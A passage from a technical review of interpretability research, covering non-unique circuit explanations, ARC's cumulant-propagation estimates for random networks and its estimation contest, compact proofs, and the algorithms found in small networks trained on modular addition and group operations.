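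Many different explanations can easily fit XOR because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances for a wrong description to fail. Méloux and colleagues also did not apply the four axioms or surprise accounting, which might have rejected some of the candidates. But their criteria resemble those researchers use on language models, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

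Theory gives some reason to expect the opposite. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the same behaviour has several faithful circuits with little overlap. If each connection adds a small amount to the result, a large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets will add up to nearly the same total. Yavuz found something similar in trained language models. In 17 of 28 cases where changing 12 neurons switched a model's answer, two groups with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. This was less common when the model was confident.

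### Does it matter which explanation is right?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which are based on different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Either is good enough for people who only want predictions or control. This suits ARC, because two explanations that give equally accurate estimates are equally useful to it.

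Others reply that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a sequence of words, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

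Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis instead of the words and found much less agreement. He searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published tools, and just under half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. When he turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement was that the early layers were responsible, followed by the statement that the late layers were.

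Some of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, but 27% of same-size pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered. That is less disagreement than among random circuits, but a lot for two analysts trying to explain the same model. The two studies are compatible, since one method may keep finding versions of the same mechanism while different methods find different things. But Mahale studied only one model and one task, so it is unclear how common his result is.

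If many circuits can implement one algorithm, researchers could compare algorithms instead of circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test this by making variants of two networks and checking whether the variants' activations reveal which network they came from. The test correctly separated networks they had programmed to sort a list of numbers from others that counted its entries. It does not require anyone to state the algorithm, so it can show that two networks work alike without explaining how either one works.

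*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also looks for what different networks have in common. In six language models, it finds one direction in the activations that controls whether verbs agree with their subjects. A shared core like this is less likely to be an accident of one network or one method, but it covers only part of what each model does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single underlying explanation, given by its internal structure. This is plausible in one sense, because the weights specify exactly one sequence of operations. But several explanations become possible when researchers leave out details to make that sequence readable. An explanation that accounted for every component would rule out more alternatives, but would be harder to read.

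Two explanations of a network can fit every test and still predict different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or after someone changes part of the network. This matters most to people who want to use an explanation beyond the inputs they tested it on. Researchers have already published rival explanations of the same kind of small network trained on group operations, a family of problems that includes modular addition. To choose between such explanations, they need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results.

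## Whether prediction and readable explanation come apart

A network with random weights has no algorithm to recover, because nobody has trained it to do anything. It still has an average output, and in May 2026 ARC showed how to calculate that average from the weights, often far more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation. However, explanation does help prediction in small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, where understanding the algorithm greatly reduces the computation needed to make predictions about them.

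### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are independent normal random variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Each input consists of n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

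A given network's average output is rarely zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so their averages are positive, and the weights leading from them to a given output seldom cancel exactly. Across all random networks, the outputs average zero because positive and negative weights are equally likely. An estimator for a particular network therefore has to use its actual weights.

ARC's method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means. The second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, where the covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages. Third-order cumulants measure skewness, including patterns among three neurons at a time. All cumulants beyond the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how much the activations differ from a normal distribution.

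The method, cumulant propagation, goes as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow from those of its terms. For example, the variance of aX + bY is a² × variance of X + 2ab × covariance + b² × variance of Y.
3. Pass them through the ReLU. This step is approximate. It replaces the ReLU with a series of polynomials suited to a normal distribution, and keeps only cumulants up to a chosen order K.
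4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the means of the outputs.

Nobody runs the network on a single input.

A tiny network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) from two standard normal inputs shows where the error comes from. Each inner ReLU has a mean of about 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference were normal, the final ReLU would have a mean of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329. The true mean is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The difference is far from normal because it is zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, and the total is much closer to normal.

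With a naive version of the method, widening the network stopped improving the estimates. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the terms the series leaves out shrink as the network widens. But the variance of a single neuron does not shrink, and neither do the errors that involve it. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the single-neuron quantities more carefully, and when K is odd they also track one summary number from the next order up.

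### Accuracy, cost and depth

Wu and colleagues prove that the method can reach a given error in about 1/n of the time that sampling needs for networks of fixed depth, if the target error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, so they tested the method on ReLU networks experimentally, running each network about 17 billion times to establish the true averages.

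In networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the advantage disappeared once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network of depth L and width n, using cumulants up to order K keeps the squared error to at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width would divide this limit by eight, and doubling the depth would multiply it by eight. Raising K does not always help, since higher orders can make the estimates worse in narrow networks, and they take far more computation. At a width of 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries and a fourth-order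 table has 4.3 billion. Whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks is an open problem.

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities around 1.8 in a million, its typical error was under 30%. A sample of 5,695 runs would contain no such event 99% of the time. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

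All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

These results support ARC's claim that people can predict a network's behaviour from its weights without having an algorithm to read. The estimator is a readable algorithm, but it is the same for every network, and for any particular network it produces a large set of cumulants that nobody would try to read. The support is limited because a random network has no hidden algorithm to find, and the fact that its weights are random is already a fairly complete account of how it came to behave as it does. The results therefore don't show that prediction can work without finding the algorithm in a network that has one.

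### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC then invited others to improve on its method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest run with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average activations within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

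The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with 8 hidden layers. The leading entries appear to have been variants of ARC's third-order method, combined with small trained networks that took the cumulants as input. ARC then made the problem harder. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks kept the same width but had 32 layers, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs.

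At that depth, refined forms of sampling did better than cumulants. One strong entry, by skye_nygaard (2026), ran the network on a fixed, structured set of inputs. It had a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and used 64% of the budget. The contest scored entries by multiplying the error by the share of the budget used, and this entry's score was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling.

Another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), collected the published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* with the help of a language model. It reports that the leading published entries spread their inputs very evenly and paired each one with its negative. Many also saved computation by skipping neurons that had not fired in a trial run, so they made some use of the network's internals. The best published mechanistic entry cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at layer 32, but its error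 was still nearly eight times that of the best structured inputs on the same networks. The organisers removed two entries at the top of the public ranking, whose accuracy no published technique could explain.

ARC's conjectured error formula predicts much of this. The ratio of depth to width rose from 1/32 in the warm-up to 1/8 in Phase 1, which multiplies the error limit by 4³ = 64 for a third-order method. ARC responded by changing the networks again. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the new networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, a ratio of 1/64, and the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due on 15 November.

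The Phase 1 results count against ARC's existing methods at large depth. We can infer little from them about the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best possible method rather than the best one contestants could find in six weeks. But they show that low error is poor evidence that anyone has analysed the network, since the most accurate published entries achieved it mainly by running the network on well-chosen inputs.

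*Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* describes one contestant's entry, a model trained on many random networks to predict the averages directly from the weights. People can read neither the network nor the estimator. The estimates were poor, with a squared error about 60 times that of skye_nygaard's entry, but nothing rules out a more accurate estimator of this kind.

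The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given up on reading the network, but it still wants people to be able to understand the estimation method, so accuracy alone would not satisfy it. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer a separate prize for the method that most improves people's understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, or in indecipherable code optimised by a language model.

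### An attempt to define "mechanistic" by accuracy

If mechanistic estimates always beat sampling, researchers could find them by searching for estimators that beat sampling, without defining "mechanistic" exactly. ARC spent about a person-year on this idea. The squared error of a sampling estimate after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to keep the sum of its squared errors finite.

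The conjecture is very likely false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, which they verified in Lean. They found estimators with the extra speed for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. They regard the counterexample as only slightly bad news for the matching sampling principle, which requires estimators only to match sampling.

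Even if the conjecture had been true, the wrong methods would have passed the test. Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often beats ordinary sampling in the same way, although it involves no reasoning about the network. A method can therefore predict accurately without providing any explanation, readable or not.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

The best evidence that prediction and readable explanation go together comes from trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, that output the largest of K input numbers. The last position attends mostly to the largest number, and the network copies that number to its output.

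Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that such a network is right at least a certain share of the time. The most obvious way is to run the network on every input. With four numbers, each from 1 to 64, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for writing proofs between these extremes.

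A proof that uses knowledge of how the network works can skip most of the inputs. The last position's attention score for a number depends only on that number, the last number and their positions, so the proof does not have to check every sequence separately. For each possible pair of largest and last numbers, it can find which remaining numbers would most harm the network's answer. The work then scales with 64³, about 260,000, regardless of the sequence's length. Shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and bound how far the real scores can differ from it.

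A proof that ignores detail can be shorter, but it has to allow for the worst that the detail could do, so shorter proofs tend to guarantee a lower accuracy. For a given length, a more faithful account of the network gives a higher guarantee, so Gross and colleagues suggest using the guarantee to grade the account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a general test. A program takes the network and someone's explanation of it and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The researcher judges the explanation by how close the guarantee comes to the real accuracy and how much computation the program used. Unlike most tests, this one automatically penalises vague explanations, because an explanation that rules out very little cannot support a strong guarantee.

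The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no usable pattern. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. With 64 errors of equal size, this worst case is eight times the typical total. The problem gets worse when the network multiplies several such approximations together, and larger networks have many more layers in which this can happen. Gross and colleagues also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about copying the number to the output, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

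These experiments are good evidence that understanding a network reduces the compute needed to predict its behavior, at least when its algorithm is simple. They are weaker evidence that prediction requires an algorithm people can read. People supplied the explanations here, but the checking program would accept one that no person could follow. The work also shows that a readable algorithm may not be enough, since the unexplained remainder weakened the guarantees even in a one-layer transformer whose algorithm fits in a sentence.

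### A heuristic estimate for the same task

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with a typical case, which ARC had already tried on a similar network. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that receives ten different numbers from 1 to 64 and gives a probability for each possible answer. He wanted to estimate the average probability it gives to the correct answer. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, so he could not run them all.

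For each possible largest number, his estimator first works out how the attention scores are distributed, separately for the largest number and for the others. It uses these distributions to estimate how much attention the largest number gets, then the network's score for every possible answer, and finally the probability on the right answer. It describes each distribution by ten values, the averages of its ten equal slices. When it combines quantities whose relationship is unknown, it treats them as independent. A proof could not assume independence, but doing so allows unrelated errors to cancel.

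For the fully trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true figure 0.99990. This match is not very impressive, because a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. Gabriel Wu also ran a harder test on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, comparing the estimates with sampled results. The estimates were too high by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling with 400 runs would have had a typical error no larger than that, so the method had not clearly beaten sampling.

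He was "somewhat satisfied" with the result and thought the estimator was doing something right. The estimator also depended on a readable account of the network, because ARC had to know what the network does with the largest number to decide to treat it separately from the rest. But he strongly suspected that the explanation would fail surprise accounting, since it would contain more bits of surprise than the network's parameters allow. If so, ARC had a readable algorithm and a fairly good prediction, but not a full understanding by its own standard.

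### From random weights to trained ones

The evidence from transformers that find the largest number and from random networks doesn't settle whether predicting how large trained networks behave requires a readable algorithm, because the transformers had simple algorithms that people could already describe and the random networks had none.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, with the result on random networks in its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* as part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much more difficult. An early sign of this difficulty appeared when Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one. They adjusted the weights to reduce an estimated error rather than a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less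 efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

Training can also create patterns that low-order cumulants miss. For example, ten neurons could each output +1 or −1, with nine behaving like independent coin tosses and the tenth outputting the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are independent of one another, so every cumulant that links different neurons is zero up to the ninth order. If we tracked only the first four orders, all ten would look independent, even though the other nine determine the tenth. This arrangement is extremely unlikely with random weights, but training could produce it if it lowered the loss. Tracking everything up to the tenth order is infeasible, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants.

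The estimator would therefore need advice about which higher-order patterns matter in a particular network, and ARC hopes to collect that advice during training. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution. The advice would describe the structure, and the method would treat the rest as noise. ARC doubts this works as it stands, because a network could begin by irreversibly scrambling its own weights, and the structure that mattered would then be in the scrambled result.

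There is still a reasonable case for starting with random networks. A trained network keeps much of its initial disorder, and analyzing a circuit often leaves a messy remainder that nobody can explain. The work on compact proofs left such a remainder in a very small network. A method that handled the disorder well would let researchers focus on the structure.

Whether people can read the explanation also depends on the advice. If a trained network needs only a short list of patterns that people can recognise, writing that list would go a long way towards a readable algorithm. But if the list is as long as the weights, as ARC's conjecture allows, an accurate prediction might come with no explanation that people can read. ARC's researchers have the opposite problem with the 432-parameter network, because they can read several of its parts but cannot turn them into an adequate prediction.

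## Small networks whose algorithms have been read off

The best evidence that people can read a whole trained network comes from small networks trained on tasks with an exact mathematical rule. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 50 + 80 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task and used its weights to work out an algorithm that fits in a few lines. Other researchers soon found different algorithms in very similar networks, and no one explained in detail how the MLP layer of such a network performs its part of the computation until late 2024.

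### A clock with 113 marks

The network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 112, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers, c. According to Nanda and colleagues, it does this in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two angles using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
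3. For each candidate c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, counting up by one moves 14/113 of the way round the circle. Ignoring complete turns, 50 is 22/113 of a turn from the start and 80 is 103/113 of a turn from it. These add up to 125/113 of a turn, which is the same position as 12/113, where 17 is also located.

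A single frequency picks the right answer only by a tiny margin. Eight steps of 14 make 112, almost exactly one full turn, so at frequency 14 any two numbers that are 8 apart are nearly in the same place. The other frequencies separate them, as these scores for 50 + 80 show:

| Candidate c | Score at frequency 14 | Total over all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
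| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

The totals count all five frequencies equally, but the real network gives some more weight than others. No wrong answer scores above 33, so the correct answer, 17, has the highest score by a wide margin.

### How well the algorithm fits the network

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly. They compared the algorithm with the weights and activations at each stage. The weights that convert the input numbers into activations consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. The weights leading from the 512 MLP neurons to the scores matched a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55%. The predicted sum of cosines accounted for 95% of the variation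 in the scores.

They also replaced parts of the network with formulas, much as Christiano had proposed. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy. Deleting everything in the scores except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, and deleting any one of the five raised it a lot. This is a much better result than the handwritten curve detectors achieved. However, they did not replace the other 79 neurons, and the network's loss was already so close to zero that even a 70% change is tiny in absolute terms.

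The algorithm also helped to explain why the network improved suddenly, long after it had memorised its training examples. It got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only its five frequencies, and without them. The algorithm had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

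*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and correctly predicted two new effects from this. These predictions make the explanation more convincing than if it only fit the data it came from. But measuring the algorithm as it forms requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers could not have used these measurements to predict when the improvement would come.

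### A similar network with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and found that a small change to the network produces a different algorithm. When they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally, the network could no longer use attention to multiply the cosines and sines together, and it learned what they called the Pizza algorithm.

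Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 in clock arithmetic. 10 and 6 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. ReLU neurons can do this because it requires absolute values and no multiplication.

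The weakness of Pizza is that two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are in the same place. The formula for the scores reflects this. If x and y are the angles for a and b, and z is the angle for c, then

Clock score = cos(x + y − z)

Pizza score = |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z).

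The extra factor is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite, so all the candidates get similar scores. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles at different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. They also found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

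They then trained many networks with different amounts of ordinary attention. Networks with a lot of it tended to learn Clock, and those with little, Pizza. The boundary was fairly sharp and depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to use a mixture. All of them gave the right answer on every test pair, so nobody could have told the two algorithms apart by checking the answers.

Only 34.31% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others placed the numbers along lines or on more complicated curves, and the researchers left them for future study. Their cutoff for counting an arrangement as circular was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had nearly circular ones. Still, by 2023 people could read the algorithm in some networks that add modulo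 a small number, but not yet in most of the networks in this experiment.

### Opening the last layer

Even for the circular networks, nobody had explained how the MLP layer turned its inputs into outputs. Researchers knew what went in and what came out only by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for Pizza networks that add modulo 59.

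The direction of the midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, φ, and that its outgoing weights follow a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be the integral

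∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) × cos(z + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(s − z),

taken over the whole circle, where s is the angle of the sum and z the angle of the candidate answer. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. The real network has 512 neurons shared among four frequencies, and its total differs from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also used the compact proofs approach to try to prove, without running every input, that the error was small. They could guarantee only that it was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They knew that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but could not find a quick way to calculate by how much. The description therefore seems right, but people don't understand it well enough to prove more than a rough version of it.

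The network was thought to use Pizza, but the Pizza formula explained less of the variation in its scores (86%) than the Clock formula did (98%). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency. This wave helps the right answer most when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen these extra waves and concluded that they did not matter much to the network's answers. An explanation can therefore account for 86% of the variation in a network's scores and still leave out part of its algorithm.

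They checked the account on 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, as the account requires, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The other 24 fit less well. All 151 had constant attention, so the experiment does not directly cover the network in which Nanda and colleagues found the Clock.

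### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it is 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

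This does not work exactly for 113, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with approximate lists. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers 8 or 16 away from it, such as 9, 25 and 33. Frequency 42 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers 35 away, such as 52 and 95. Each frequency leaves a different list of candidates, with 17 at the centre of every list. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

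They tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with simple combinations of waves generally left the accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated combinations. This study looked for waves in the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues had looked for circles in the representation of the inputs. Some of the networks that seemed to have no circles may therefore use the same algorithm.

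*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shapes the activations form. It shows that the flat disc of midpoints in a Pizza network is a projection of a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface found in other networks, and argues that all these networks tend to end up with the same pattern of scores.

I find this convincing as a description of what the networks have in common, but it leaves out details that someone might need. Clock and Pizza do worse on different pairs of inputs, and the description of the shared algorithm doesn't include those pairs. To predict where a particular network is most likely to fail, a person would still have to find out which version it uses.

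A network with one hidden layer that receives the numbers directly uses all the possible frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

Several papers from 2026 examine why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training does not have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and that an earlier theory assumed the answer by describing the weights as waves from the start. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that networks trained on a related task learn their waves one after another, in order of importance. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports what looks like the known circuit inside a network trained on a larger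 arithmetic task, where one neuron's responses almost perfectly matched a published formula. This is a small piece of evidence that what people learn from a tiny network can help them recognise part of a bigger one.

### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always gives another operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order of the shuffles matters. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine shuffles and came to different conclusions about how it works.

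In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies square tables of numbers called matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its MLP layer, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

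Their evidence resembled the evidence for the Clock. The network appeared to use two sets of matrices. One set consists of single numbers that record whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other consists of 4-by-4 tables. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest of the variation reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the 4-by-4 products from the MLP layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

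The multiplication itself was the weak point of the explanation. Among the neurons that handled the 4-by-4 tables, the product of the two matrices accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in activations. The separate matrices for the two inputs accounted for about 77%, and the remaining 12% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues thought this remainder might be a side effect of multiplying with a single ReLU.

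Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no need for matrix multiplication. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values before its ReLU, and these values depended on simple facts about the two shuffles.

One neuron helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position p, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position q to position 1. The combined shuffle therefore moves the card from 5 to 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron assigns the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five possible positions p, assigns the opposite values to the positions q, and adds the two values together. The sum is zero only when p = q. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output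 in those cases.

The card has moved from position 5 to position 1 exactly when neither neuron is active. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of positions, and together their results identify the shuffle. The network works largely by elimination, but its neurons also test other properties, such as whether the combined shuffle is even or odd.

Both explanations passed their proponents' tests because the two overlap mathematically. Any quantity that depends only on where a shuffle sends one card is a combination of the entries in the 4-by-4 tables, plus a constant. Someone who looks for those tables in the weights will therefore find them whether or not the network multiplies anything, and deleting them will ruin its performance either way. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to look at individual neurons. Stander and colleagues did this, which is a good reason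 to prefer their account. But they concluded from the disagreement that, even for such a simple and well-understood task, it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident of the result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two. They described a further structure in the networks, which they called the ρ-set circuit, and checked their account by turning it into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. This is a better test here than deleting components, which can support an explanation that identifies the right tables but gives the wrong reason they matter. A proof must rely on the stated reason to guarantee anything about the networks' answers.

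McCracken and colleagues think that lists of candidates, exact or approximate, will explain networks trained on any group. They base this on modular addition and shuffles, which they describe as the two extremes of how much structure a group can have. Nobody in either project tested the groups in between. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the general case theoretically, using the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues started from.

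### Extracting programs automatically

All these explanations took people a long time to find. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs with no human help. It works as follows:

1. It looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with 100% accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, for example by rounding weights that are nearly whole numbers.
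3. It groups the hidden states into clusters, and tries to read each cluster as a list of bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a table of rules for moving from one state to the next.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and writes them out as a program.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. One of them was binary addition, where it recovered the method children learn at school, adding one column at a time and carrying. Michaud and colleagues then proved that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. Testing could not have shown this, so the proof is a good example of what people gain from a readable algorithm. But the proof covers only the program. The network stores its carry as an imprecise number, so it could still fail on inputs much longer than those tested.

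The simplification step made the result much easier to read. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program full of unexplained constants such as 198, 472 and 483. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs gave the same answers, so a program can be exact, short and written in Python and still be hard to understand.

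The failures included some very easy tasks, such as finding the largest number so far. Michaud and colleagues identified two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states were slightly too noisy for the system, and the table of rules contained a few wrong entries. A person could often see the pattern anyway, so better software might solve these cases. In other tasks, such as finding which digit has appeared most often, the network kept track of a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to find.

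The 52% success rate also comes from favourable cases. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks they thought a recurrent network could learn, and dropped any on which training failed to reach perfect accuracy. That rule would have excluded a network like ARC's 432-parameter one, which is right 95% of the time. The AI models in the Breakout experiment had a similar advantage.

### A network that had not learned the rule

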